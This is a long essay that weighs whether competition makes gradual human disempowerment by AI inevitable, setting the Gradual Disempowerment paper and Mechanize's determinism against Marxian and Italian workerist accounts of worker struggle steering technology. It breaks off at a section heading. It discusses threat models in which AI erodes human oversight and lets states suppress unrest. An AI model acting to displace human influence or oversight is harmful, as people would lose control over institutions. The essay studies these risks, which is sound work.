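# Worker resistance, technology choice and the claim that AI disempowerment is inevitable

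## The claim that competition makes AI disempowerment inevitable

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as artificial intelligence takes over the work through which they now participate. Unlike the better-known scenario in which a powerful AI system suddenly seizes control, it doesn't require anyone to plan it or any machine to disobey. Firms hand tasks to AI because it does them more cheaply, governments follow, and people end up living under institutions that no longer respond to them. In most versions, competition drives this process, because a firm or state that declines to automate will lose out to one that automates and so has no real choice. This claim can be called competitive necessity.

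A Marxian tradition disputes the claim that competition makes AI disempowerment inevitable. In Marx's vocabulary, capital is wealth that its owner uses to get back more than he laid out, and it includes machines, buildings and the money for wages when they serve that purpose. A class is a group of people who share a position in production, above all those who own capital and those who have to sell their ability to work. Relations of production are the terms on which these people deal with each other: who owns the equipment, gives orders, does the work and keeps the product. Operaismo, or workerism, an Italian Marxist current of the 1960s, treated workers' struggle as a cause of capitalist development. The American historian David Noble pursued a related idea in his history of automatic machine tools. On this view, managers choose machines partly with their workers in mind, and might have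 chosen differently if the balance of power between them had been different.

This tradition most directly opposes technological determinism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change, from a weak form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum matters more. Competitive necessity differs slightly because it places the compulsion in rivalry between firms and between states, but the practical result is much the same, since people adapt to whatever the rivalry selects.

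### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the argument at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the present, where economies, cultures and states produce outcomes that people broadly want. People bring some of this about deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Most of it, they think, happens because institutions cannot run without people. Consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent of US GDP, and payments to labour have stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, so humans supply most of the work and most of the demand. Someone who wants a coffee can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and she has the money because somebody else wants her work.

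Governments depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers, officials and a good deal of willing compliance. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly for the view that this dependence pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. They contrast this with rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and whose rulers can more easily ignore their citizens. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. Culture has a similar limit, since beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out.

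AI could remove this dependence. Earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to move into others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to do both. If it becomes a better substitute for people in nearly all cognitive work, displaced workers have no related tasks to move into, and wages stop being people's main source of income. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. People might still grow richer while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to obtain necessities because the machine economy prices them out of land and energy.

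According to this argument, competition would lead people to allow their own disempowerment. AI systems can be copied for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers of people must pay payroll taxes and obey minimum-wage and safety law, while AI labour carries few equivalent costs. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions that AI makes faster and better will fall behind, and close human oversight will also put them at a disadvantage. Expectations speed up the process, because if AI looks likely to take over a skill, fewer people learn it and fewer firms pay for the training, which leaves everyone more reliant on AI later. States face military as well as economic pressure. Kulveit and colleagues write that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

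Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution can reliably protect people from another, such as the state by regulating firms or voters by disciplining the state, because influence runs in both directions. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend their gains on lobbying and persuasion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Even successful protection can leave people more vulnerable to the institution that provides it. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, citizens can live without wages, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes, and they have lost much of the economic power they might have used to hold it to account. If the state instead protects people from manipulative AI-made culture, it gains power over what they read and believe.

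### How much of this is inevitable

Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as "a substantial risk" rather than an inevitability, and they conclude that it is "currently possible to intervene". Their proposals include measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation, and developing AI delegates to represent individual people. They acknowledge that limits on AI sacrifice some of its value, and that the incentive to evade the limits grows with the value sacrificed. A country that restricts AI alone may also lose economic weight to countries that do not. They think such limits will serve mostly as "stopgaps", and that nobody yet has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

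The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, shows the same mixture in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Competitive pressures, he says, "are really going to force people into that situation", even if everybody would prefer to keep humans in charge. Once machines operate better than surgeons, a hospital that lets a human operate will look irresponsible. But he also expects AI to help people see trouble coming and coordinate against it, and he finds it "not at all clear" which force will dominate. He worries that people have a lot of influence now but coordinate badly. Later they or their machines may coordinate well, but by then people may have little influence left.

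So "inevitable" overstates the paper's conclusion. The word better fits one step of the argument, the sentence about displacement, which contains no "could" or "may". That sentence is most plausible when parties resist one at a time. A firm that keeps its staff while its rivals dismiss theirs may well go out of business. A rule that binds the whole industry would prevent domestic rivals from gaining this advantage, though foreign rivals may still have it. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued that economic and military competition can constrain large-scale outcomes even where each actor is free, for a time, to make an uncompetitive choice. Much therefore depends on how long that freedom lasts and on whether those who resist can bind their competitors too.

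### A stronger determinism

Mechanize, a company devoted to automating the entire economy, makes a stronger claim. An essay on its website, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can delay the water with barriers, but it still reaches the valley floor. The essay argues that much the same inventions will arrive, in much the same order and by a similar route, whatever anyone chooses now.

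Barnett and colleagues infer from historical examples that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. British and German engineers ran the first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency and a tax bureaucracy, although its societies had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years.

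Barnett and colleagues also consider technologies that people have tried to restrain. They say nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal and gas do nearly the same job at nearly the same price. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else matches them, and many countries built them despite international efforts at control. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed in the nineteenth century, and American restrictions on encryption failed in the 1990s. Human cloning seems to be an exception, but they argue that it would take decades or centuries to yield a competitive advantage, so we can learn little from a single generation of restraint.

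They then argue that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer of autonomous robots could send a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms with no human present. They think this holds for virtually every job, and they welcome the change because they expect it to bring medical cures and great abundance.

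Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, answers them point by point. He also has a stake, having co-founded Workshop Labs, which is trying to build AI models that act for individual users. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides, before anyone is born, who will be saved. Drago disputes the claim that societies converge by pointing out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. He uses renewable energy to answer the claim that nobody can steer. Governments and investors paid for solar power while it was still uneconomic, larger-scale production lowered its price, and it now competes with fossil fuels.

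The wheel is a weaker example than it looks. Drago grants that going without it may have held those societies back. Barnett and colleagues could add that the Aztecs had no neighbours with carts to compete against, and that they fared badly once the Spanish arrived. At most, the case shows that societies can choose their technology when competition is weak. Renewable energy is much better evidence, because it concerns two ways of doing the same job in a market where price matters. Even so, solar power eventually had to become cheap, which took decades of support.

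Drago is more convincing on the logic. Barnett and colleagues begin with a claim about technology in general and then retreat to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. If they treat people's rejection of a technology as proof that it lacked such an advantage, no historical case could count against them. Their treatment of cloning comes close to this. Drago's alternative is AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, though he does not promise that it will win. He thinks its best chance is now, while ordinary people still earn enough to be valuable customers for it. Once automation has taken their incomes, that market may disappear.

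Drago also argues that people who believe in inevitability do not act as if they do. Mechanize ends its essay by advertising for engineers. Marx, Drago says, called the proletarian revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. This proves little, since one can think an outcome certain and still want it sooner, as Barnett and colleagues say they do. The comparison with Marx is relevant, though, because Marxism has a determinist side. *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Mechanize, is by a writer who accepts the label of technodeterminist and holds that one can substantially predict what a society is like from how it produces, and plenty of Marxists would agree. An answer to the argument from competition has to come from the part of Marxism that allows for conflict to change the outcome.

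### Invention, deployment and form

Much of this dispute conflates three predictions: that somebody will invent a given technology, that firms and states will deploy it, and that they will deploy it in one particular form even though other workable forms exist. Evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

Simultaneous discovery supports only the prediction about invention. Without Hall and Héroult, somebody else would probably have found their process before long, but that doesn't show how smelters would organise the work or who on the shop floor would have the authority to stop it. Nuclear weapons support a prediction about invention and stockpiling, but no state has exploded one in war since 1945, so states can badly want a weapon and still not use it. Barnett and colleagues make a large concession about deployment: "Delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Their claim about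 the form AI will take relies almost entirely on the room-cleaning example, which is an argument from cost. It assumes that a robot cleans as well as a person at a lower price, and that the buyer decides alone. The argument may well be right about rooms, but the examples of the aluminium smelters and the Aztecs don't show that it applies to other work.

Jedlička borrows a useful image from Alex Roland, who wrote on war and technology. In this image, technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People therefore make choices at two points, when a technology is invented and when it is adopted. The image leaves out the choice of what form the technology takes. The same advance in AI might go into a system that takes over a claims clerk's job or into one that the clerk consults and can overrule, and an employer who has decided to adopt AI still has to choose between them.

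The Marxian challenge is mainly to the claim that a technology's form is fixed. Noble asked which method of automating machine tools managers adopted and who controlled the machines afterwards, and he did not need to deny that someone would automate them. The challenge also applies, less directly, to deployment, since organised workers may delay a machine, keep it out of some jobs, or make the employer pay for introducing it. It barely affects the claim that a technology will be invented, so it should not be read as a prediction that workers can keep AI from existing.

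One need not be a Marxist to deny that AI's form is fixed. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, find "an implicit technological determinism" in the dominant Silicon Valley programme, which treats AI as having an internal logic that favours automation. They think AI could equally develop in ways that make people and teams more capable. They blame the present bias partly on economic incentives and partly on the intellectual culture of computer science. The socialist magazine Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) emphasises the role of employers: the first computers "were designed with labor discipline in mind", and today's AI industry is "finishing the job". The difference matters in practice because better arguments and different research grants might change the habits of a discipline, but they will do less to change an employer's interest in cheap and obedient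 labour.

In the gradual disempowerment argument, people lose influence only if AI replaces them, so it matters a great deal whether firms use AI to replace workers or to assist them. Kulveit and colleagues list among their open research questions how to tell AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. If firms can adopt AI in a form that keeps people necessary, the technology's capability alone does not imply that people will lose influence. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that competition also determines which form firms adopt. Where replacing people is far cheaper than assisting them, firms that assist will shrink, whatever their workers want. The disagreement is then about how large the cost difference is, and whether workers or governments can hold every competitor to the more expensive form.

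Part of the competitive pressure may also come from belief. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that confidence in AI's transformative effect itself creates pressure to move first. This pressure is real, because a firm has to deal with a rival's heavy spending even if the reason for it is foolish. But a race based on expectations could slow if those expectations changed, unlike a race based on a real gap in costs.

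### The missing opposition

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, has a broader objection. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is still essentially deterministic, as is a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. Both, he says, include only positive feedback, in which each change reinforces the next, and leave out negative feedback, in which the damage provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. He attributes the omission to the scenarios' view of society as a set of interacting systems, which sociologists have long criticised for neglecting agency and conflict. As a result, people in both scenarios barely resist as society slides towards catastrophe.

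He has historical reasons to expect resistance. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, and unions in the creative industries now bargain and strike over AI. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union has stronger traditions of labour protection than the United States and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict deployment directly. He thinks this makes a single "global and permanent" disempowerment less likely. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which fear or expectation of advanced AI redirects its development, possibly before the feared technology exists. A forecast that assumes people will passively accept disempowerment could then prove wrong because it prompts them to resist.

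His complaint about feedback goes too far. Kulveit and colleagues count strikes and boycotts among the means by which people steer the economy, though they expect unions to lose leverage as AI alternatives appear. They also discuss revolution, and argue that AI could let a state predict and shut down unrest. Their discussion of how institutions check one another is about negative feedback and why it might fail. His objection is fair in one respect, because they don't discuss who would organise, what those people could realistically demand, or how employers might change the technology in response.

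Jedlička does not himself explain how resistance affects an employer's decision about which machine to install. He gives good grounds for expecting conflict over AI, but people can fight hard over a machine and still end up working with the one their employer wanted, so an argument that conflict would lead to a different machine needs that explanation. He notes that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived. He also allows that a defeated revolt can entrench the order it attacked, and that disempowerment might proceed for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

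## Marx and Italian workerism on why machines are introduced

Both sides of the dispute over technological determinism can cite Karl Marx. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), he remarked that "the handmill gives you society with the feudal lord", while the steam mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Taken as his theory, this remark places him with those who think technology determines the shape of society. Twenty years later, in the chapter on machinery in the first volume of *Capital*, he described employers promoting new machines to beat strikes. If that chapter is his theory instead, one can ask of any machine who wanted it and whom they hoped to defeat with it.

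### Two readings of Marx

The determinist reading relies mainly on a preface that Marx wrote in 1859. He says there that people enter into relations of production "appropriate to a given stage" in the growth of their productive forces, and that law and politics rest on those relations. As the productive forces grow, they come into conflict with the relations, which turn into "fetters", and a period of social revolution begins. Readers who take "productive forces" to mean machines get a theory in which technology drives history.

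MacKenzie (1984) shows in *Marx and the Machine* how much that substitution assumes. Strong determinism requires technology to develop by itself as well as to shape society. But Marx counted workers' skill, knowledge and experience among the productive forces, so people's activity is part of what drives history in his account, and he doesn't say in the preface that the forces grow by themselves. "Determine" can mean either to compel or to set limits, and a technology might limit which social arrangements are possible while leaving people to fight over those that remain. The handmill remark is also poor history, since Marc Bloch, a historian of the Middle Ages, found evidence that feudal lords tried to suppress handmills because they could collect dues more easily at a central water mill.

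The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the preface a more careful defence in 1978. His thesis, the primacy of the productive forces, is that a society has its economic structure because that structure gives its productive forces scope to develop further. MacKenzie quotes him as saying that the structure "obtains because it provides such scope". This is a functional explanation, like a biologist's statement that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them to fly. It allows for society to influence how machines develop. Cohen needs capitalist relations to have a large effect on machinery, since he explains the existence of capitalism by that effect.

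To refute Cohen, one would have to show that employers chose less productive machines for the sake of power, and kept doing so for a long time without losing out to rivals who chose better ones. Showing that employers shaped their machines is not enough. His thesis also needs some process that eliminates arrangements which hold production back, and the obvious candidate is competition among firms and among states. His view is therefore close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect those who resist automation to lose out to those who do not.

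### Machines against strikes

MacKenzie leaves Cohen's argument unchallenged and turns to the chapters of *Capital* where Marx discussed technology at length. Marx's account begins before any new machinery, when merchants employed impoverished spinners and weavers to do the same work as before, often at home, on equipment the merchants now owned. These workers were hard to control. Many took Monday off, and some embezzled the yarn. Employers gathered them under one roof, which made supervision easier, and then split up the work, so that the wire for a needle might pass through seventy-two or even ninety-two people's hands. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating machines, explained one advantage of this in 1832. An employer who divides a job can buy exactly the skill each step needs, whereas a craftsman doing the whole job must be skilled enough for the hardest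 step.

Yet these workshops still relied on skilled workers, who used their skill to resist. Marx thought machinery solved this problem for employers. He defined a machine as a mechanism that performs, with its own tools, the operations a worker used to perform with similar tools. Engineers preferred definitions based on levers or the source of power, but Marx wanted one that reflected what had happened to the worker. Once the tool was in the machine, the employer could set the pace, hire cheaper workers and lengthen the working day.

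Marx added that employers used particular inventions against workers in particular disputes. He drew on Andrew Ure, whose *Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) praised calico-printing, warp-dressing and automatic spinning machines because they helped employers control unruly workmen. Marx thought one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to give employers "weapons against working-class revolt."

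Later historians partly agree. MacKenzie cites David Landes, who wrote that textile manufacturers introduced automatic spinning equipment and power looms sporadically, largely in response to strikes and threats of strikes. Tine Bruland re-examined three of the old cases and concluded that industrial conflict can prompt invention. Much of the evidence, however, comes from inventors' recollections or from men like Ure, who was writing propaganda for the factory system. Many people in early nineteenth-century Britain believed that strikes caused inventions, but MacKenzie warns that few historians had checked this belief against the development of individual machines.

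Ure's hopes are also weak evidence of what machines actually did. He expected the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, to restore order among the workers. William Lazonick's research shows that in Lancashire the men who minded the mules kept their position, built a strong union, and won standard wage lists. New England mill owners who later turned to another method, ring spinning, recommended it as a curb on "obstreperous" workers, meaning mule minders.

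These histories mostly concern when employers mechanised. Marx wavered on whether employers also wanted a different kind of machine. In one passage he approved of workers who had learned to distinguish machinery from "its employment by capital" and to attack the social order. In another he wrote that capitalist production takes a specific form "at the technological level too". MacKenzie suggests that historians look for cases where people could have built or used a machine differently, and then ask why they did not. If the parties' relative power decided between workable options, the choice of technology was contingent. David Noble's research on automatic machine tools follows this method.

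### Panzieri and the objectivists

In 1961 the Italian socialist Raniero Panzieri argued that capitalism affects technology itself as well as its use. His essay *The capitalist use of machinery* used Marx to argue against people he called "objectivists". It appeared in the first issue of *Quaderni Rossi* (Red Notebooks), a journal he helped to found in Turin after falling out with the Socialist Party's leaders.

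The objectivists were on Panzieri's own side. He explicitly left out writers who defended capitalism and addressed a debate within the Italian trade-union movement that went back to a 1956 conference on technical change at the Gramsci Institute in Rome. His main target was a 1957 book by S. Leonardi that grew out of it. As Panzieri presents them, the objectivists accepted that modern factories broke work into fragments, but thought automation would eventually put the fragments back together and create jobs with more responsibility. They saw a rational side even in systems for timing each movement of a worker, because a technician who studies times has to study methods as well. They thought unions should accept what was rational in the new organisation and correct the distortions that capitalist use had added.

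Panzieri replies that the rational part and the capitalist part are the same thing. He starts from the wage contract, in which workers sell their labour one by one. They begin to cooperate only inside the factory, under the employer's direction, so the extra output from working together appears to be the employer's doing. The employer's plan coordinates people who could not otherwise combine their work, and it also commands them. Machinery gives much of this command a physical form, so that the speed of the line looks like a technical fact. A timing system specifies both how to make a part and how fast someone has to move while making it, and removing the required speed would not leave a neutral method. He concludes that capitalist use is not "a mere distortion" of some development that is rational in itself, because "capital has determined technological development".

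This conclusion has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker one, every actual use of machines involves somebody's power over somebody else, but other people could use the same machines differently. In the stronger one, the employer's command is built into the design, so new owners who kept the equipment would also keep much of the subordination. Panzieri supports both. He calls for "the socialist use of machines", which suggests the machines could stay, but also for a "radically new rationality" in production. He is also undecided about the Soviet Union, granting that despotism survived in its factories without private owners but calling it precarious because it had lost its basis in ownership. The weaker version follows fairly well from his argument, but the stronger one needs evidence about particular machines, which his essay, built from Marx's texts and union documents, does not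 provide.

Panzieri is clearer about the future. He denies that technical development contains any "occult factor" that guarantees the end of existing class relations. Automation gives employers new ways to consolidate their power, but it may also give workers new opportunities. For example, Leonardi had noticed that where production flows continuously, a single worker who arrives late or slows down can disrupt a whole line of machines. But such opportunities have no effect unless workers act on them. By this reasoning, greater AI capability would guarantee neither the abundance that Barnett and colleagues expect nor the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

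Panzieri quotes Marx's view that workers' incomes can rise as capital grows while the workers become more dependent on it, forging their own "golden chains". The relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear looks similar, but they attribute it to institutions no longer needing people, whereas Marx was writing about a system that controlled workers while relying heavily on their labour.

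### Tronti's reversal

Mario Tronti, who had worked with Panzieri on *Quaderni Rossi*, left to co-found another journal, *Classe Operaia* (Working Class). In *Lenin In England*, published in its first issue, Tronti (1964) wrote that the whole left, himself included, had been wrong to put "capitalist development first, and workers second". He put the workers' struggle first, and argued that at an advanced stage capitalist development follows workers' struggles, which set its pace.

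Tronti's example was the growth of a single world market. Economists would explain it by firms' need for customers, but Tronti explained it by employers' need to control workers, whose movements already crossed borders and could not be contained in a free-trade zone. He offered no evidence favouring his explanation over the economists'. He reprinted the article in *Workers and Capital* (1966). According to Viewpoint Magazine's *The NEP of Classe Operaia* (2016), that book codified the main propositions of operaismo. These included the claim that capital develops largely in response to what workers do on their own initiative, and the "strategy of refusal", by which workers would make a revolution by withdrawing from capitalist production.

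The best case for the reversal is Marx's own account of the length of the working day, which Panzieri sets out in *Surplus value and planning*. The first owners of a new machine made exceptional profits, which encouraged them to run it for longer hours. Workers rebelled, and the state eventually limited the working day. Employers who could no longer lengthen the day then tried to get more out of each hour, with faster machinery and closer attention from the people who tended it. Later research gives this some support. G. N. von Tunzelmann, whom MacKenzie cites, found that the wish to get more work out of a given time was an important reason for raising boiler pressures and running speeds in British cotton mills, although the Ten Hours Act may not have been the only cause.

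The workers in this account won shorter hours, an important gain, but each hour's work became harder and the factory acquired more advanced machinery. Tronti admitted that the choices workers impose on employers "run the risk of giving strength to capital". He blamed this on poor organisation, since workers without a revolutionary party could force employers to change but could not exploit the change themselves. Meanwhile, he thought, they should support capitalist development in general and oppose the particular forms it took. A shop steward deciding whether to fight a particular machine would find this advice hard to apply.

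### Alquati at Olivetti and the mass worker

In 1961 Romano Alquati studied Olivetti, a maker of typewriters and computers at Ivrea, near Turin, after the local Socialist Party offered him a modest fee to prepare a conference on the firm. He worked with Socialist and Communist activists from the plant. In *Organic Composition of Capital and Labor Power at Olivetti (1961)*, Alquati calls the method "co-research", because workers discussed the problems with him as participants and the purpose was to help them organise. Many of the activists' colleagues were wary at first because earlier sociologists had helped Olivetti speed up the work. The journal printed only part of what Alquati wrote and cut his sections on bonuses and piecework.

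Alquati's report on the strikes of 1960 and 1961 around Turin offers little support for the theory. Young workers who distrusted the unions started many of the strikes, often in a single department, and made demands the unions had not thought of. The strikes usually ended in pay settlements with some changes to piecework, and Alquati thought these settlements helped large firms make adjustments they had already planned. The biggest companies, above all FIAT, held firm. He wrote that the workers' struggles were "still functional to the system". His account is partisan, and it does not compare firms that had strikes with firms that did not. But he had reason to find that struggle was changing the factories in the workers' favour, and he reported that so far it was not.

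Alquati also noticed how much the factory depended on what its workers knew. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, recovers Alquati's distinction between control information, which managers collect to direct production, and valorising information, the small judgements and measurements by which workers turn a plan into a usable product. An employer who wants to automate the work has to obtain those judgements.

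Operaismo developed the idea of class composition from inquiries like these. The idea has a technical side, which is how employers divide work among people and machines, and a political side, which is how workers organise and what they demand. The standard example is the shift from the skilled worker to the mass worker. After the First World War, skilled metalworkers in northern Italy understood much of the production process and formed factory councils on the basis of that knowledge. Assembly lines and specialised machines later made their skills less necessary. FIAT's management divided jobs more finely from 1949, after 1953 brought in machinery that took little or no training to operate, and filled the lines with inexperienced young people. For some years the left regarded these young workers as docile and bought off with consumer goods.

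Operaismo described a new kind of worker, who did simple, interchangeable tasks, had little attachment to a trade and was central to mass production. Sergio Bologna, one of its historians, accepted that mass production on Henry Ford's model had destroyed the craft worker's position, but e-flux's *Spatial Composition* explains that he thought it had also spread the potential for revolt to a much larger group. That potential did not turn into action by itself, and FIAT's new lines had run for years with little unrest. *Spatial Composition* stresses that workers' politics cannot be inferred directly from their material conditions.

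The example gives some reason for optimism about leverage, meaning the loss workers can impose by withholding work, relative to their own loss. When employers destroyed the leverage that came from rare skill, they unintentionally created a new kind that came from continuous flow. This happened only because the new line still needed thousands of people to run it.

### Cause, brake and steering

The workerist thesis is hard to use against the claim that competition makes automation necessary, because if struggle drives technical change, more resistance may mean more automation. A strike makes employing people look more expensive and less reliable, which gives employers another reason to buy a substitute if one exists. Pasquinelli accepts something like this as a lesson of history. He holds that employers introduce automation where labour resists most and costs most, though other factors matter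 too. Tronti could accept this because he expected each round of development to produce a stronger working class. But if the new machines need hardly any workers, people who resist may only be replaced sooner.

Struggle can affect technology in several ways, though, and "driving technical change" describes only one of them. Struggle is a *cause* when an employer develops or buys a machine because workers have resisted. It is a *brake* when resistance delays a machine, keeps it out of some jobs or makes it more expensive to introduce. It is *steering* when resistance changes which of several workable designs the employer adopts, or who controls the machine afterwards. One dispute may involve all three, but they have very different implications for AI.

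Evidence that employers introduce machines partly because of worker struggle counts against technological determinism, because it shows that technology does not develop by its own logic alone. But the outcome may still be inevitable, because people's own conflicts can produce a result they have no way to avoid.

Even orthodox Marxism allows that technological development can be slowed. Stalin accepted that relations of production could speed up or slow down the productive forces, but not that they could do more. Delay may still be valuable if people use the time to make rules. But automation can also be slow because workers are poorly paid, rather than because they are strong. MacKenzie reports Ruth Schwartz Cowan's argument that American clothing manufacturers automated sewing very little beyond the sewing machine, largely because successive waves of immigrant women had learned to sew at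 home and would work for low pay.

The best example of steering in MacKenzie's survey comes from British printing, which Cynthia Cockburn studied. By the end of the nineteenth century, employers could choose among several machines for setting type. The Hattersley typesetter split the job into parts, some of which employers could give to cheaper workers, while the Linotype kept the job whole. The London Society of Compositors, the men's union, preferred the Linotype because it did not depend on "boy or girl labour", and the Linotype became the standard machine. The compositors did not stop mechanisation, but they kept some control over the new equipment. They also campaigned vigorously to keep women out of the trade, so their success came partly at the expense of other workers. Figures for what each machine cost to run would strengthen the case, since a better machine might have won without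 the union's approval.

Employers can also steer the choice of technology. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines in his farm-machinery works in Chicago, where the National Union of Iron Molders was strong. MacKenzie takes the story from Langdon Winner, who writes on the politics of technology. The machines let unskilled men do the moulding, but the castings were worse and cost more. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone. McCormick evidently paid extra for power over his workers, which is hard to explain by efficiency. Cohen could point out that the inefficient machines lasted only three years. The story is also no comfort to workers, because it was their employer who chose among the available technologies.

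Showing that power affects technology is therefore not enough to refute the claim that AI disempowerment is inevitable. For that claim to be false, workers or governments have to be able to steer AI towards a form that keeps people necessary, or restrain its development in a way that binds every serious competitor. Neither Panzieri nor Tronti closely examined how much choice competition leaves.

### What would count against the thesis

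The theory that workers' struggle explains automation can easily be stretched to fit any outcome. If an employer automates after a strike, this can be read as retaliation, and if there was no strike, as an attempt to prevent one. If he doesn't automate, it can be said that the workers have won or that they are too weak to be worth replacing. Tronti makes the problem worse by counting "organised passivity" as a form of struggle, because the absence of open conflict then also counts as evidence for the theory.

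This did not much trouble Tronti. He wrote that the unity of workers' movements could not be tested empirically, and that "the only way to prove this unity is to start organising it". He blamed the constant demand for evidence on "intellectual cowardice", although earlier in the same article he had said that a scientific thesis needs a basis in historical fact. He was trying to start a movement, and a call to organise does not have to meet the standards of a forecast, but for that reason it cannot be used to predict what firms will do with AI.

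The claim that struggle causes automation can be tested if it is confined to particular machines and dates. It would count against the claim if unionised and non-union firms with similar wages, products and markets bought the same machine at the same time, or if order books showed that managers had chosen the machine before the dispute began. Wages complicate the test, because a successful union raises them, and any economist would expect employers to save on labour that has become dearer. MacKenzie points out that Marx knew this. A Marxist adds that the cost of labour depends on law, custom, discipline and organisation. But showing that employers want control as well as cheaper labour requires cases like McCormick's, where they paid more to get control.

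A claim about steering fails if there was no workable alternative, or if the same design prevailed wherever firms used the technology, whether workers were strong or weak. MacKenzie rightly warns that alternatives can be hard to see, because people with an interest in a decision will call it technically necessary and because habit closes off other possibilities. But critics can misuse this warning, since they can always say that somebody suppressed the better machine. The safest evidence is an alternative that someone built and ran. Panzieri's stronger version of the claim, in which the employer's command is part of the design, would be weakened if identical machines left workers with real authority in one factory and none in another.

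MacKenzie argues that Marx's theory is about profit, and that neither deskilling (redesigning work so that it needs less of the worker's knowledge) nor close supervision is always the most profitable policy. Supervisors cost money, and a loyal skilled worker may be worth more than an obedient unskilled one. A firm that trains its workers and gives them more discretion can therefore be evidence against the idea that capitalists always pursue deskilling without contradicting Marx's own theory. The theory is more plausible in this form, but also less specific about what any given employer will do.

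### Pasquinelli on AI

Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, has extended this tradition to AI. In his part of Pasquinelli, Alaimo and Gandini's *AI at Work* (2024), he sorts theories of automation by their account of its source. In value theories, investors select whichever techniques promise a profit. In labour theories, a machine copies an existing division of labour. In standpoint theories, where he puts operaismo, conflict drives automation. In his 2025 lecture, he adds metric theories, in which techniques for measuring work suggest machines for doing it.

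Pasquinelli's evidence is strongest for the labour theory. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony divided the calculation of logarithmic tables into simple steps for human calculators, and Babbage then designed his Difference Engine to carry out the same steps mechanically. Pasquinelli sees AI as a much more general case, since it learns from records of what very many people have written, drawn and done, and can imitate many kinds of work. This account helps explain where the content of the machine comes from, but resistance has no obvious part in it, and the story of de Prony's tables includes no strikes.

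Pasquinelli brings in resistance with a bolder suggestion, which he credits to Antonio Negri, another leading figure of operaismo. The suggestion is that information technology developed as a counter to the social movements that followed the Second World War, and that AI is now directed at neutralising global protest movements and a new class of knowledge workers. The lecture gives no example of a laboratory, an investor or a customer acting for that reason, and no evidence that investment was heavier where such workers were better organised. A simpler explanation, that firms saw a cheaper way to do expensive work, fits the same events. As it stands, the suggestion has the same fault as Tronti's reversal.

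Some of Pasquinelli's claims about the technology have also dated. In 2024 he thought that AI automated small tasks and left an overworked human to join them together, so that it would multiply workers instead of replacing them. That describes the chatbots of the time better than today's AI agents, which carry out much longer jobs on their own. In 2025 he argued that large language models were struggling because of "model collapse", the loss of quality when developers train models on the output of other models. He took this as a sign that AI would always depend on fresh human work. Model collapse does occur in experiments, but AI systems have kept improving quickly.

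He still insists that "this destiny is not inevitable", since people can change the technical organisation of work by changing its social and political organisation. His rule that employers automate where workers resist most treats struggle as a cause of automation, but this conclusion requires that people can also steer it. The metric theory may connect the two. Employers can automate a job more easily once they have divided it up and measured it, and Pasquinelli notes that workers' resistance affects how employers do this, and therefore how the machine is designed. For instance, an insurer that wants to automate its claims department might need a detailed record of how its clerks decide claims, and the clerks might bargain over what the firm records and what it may do with the result.

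This explains how a conflict at work could affect the design of a system, which Jedlička's account of resistance did not do. Pasquinelli gives no example of this happening with AI. The closest he comes is research by Tiziano Bonini and Emiliano Treré on gig workers who trick or disrupt the software that manages them. Pasquinelli says their resistance forces the platforms to adapt and innovate, but this may only mean that the platforms get better at managing them.

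## When competition forces a choice of technology, and when it does not

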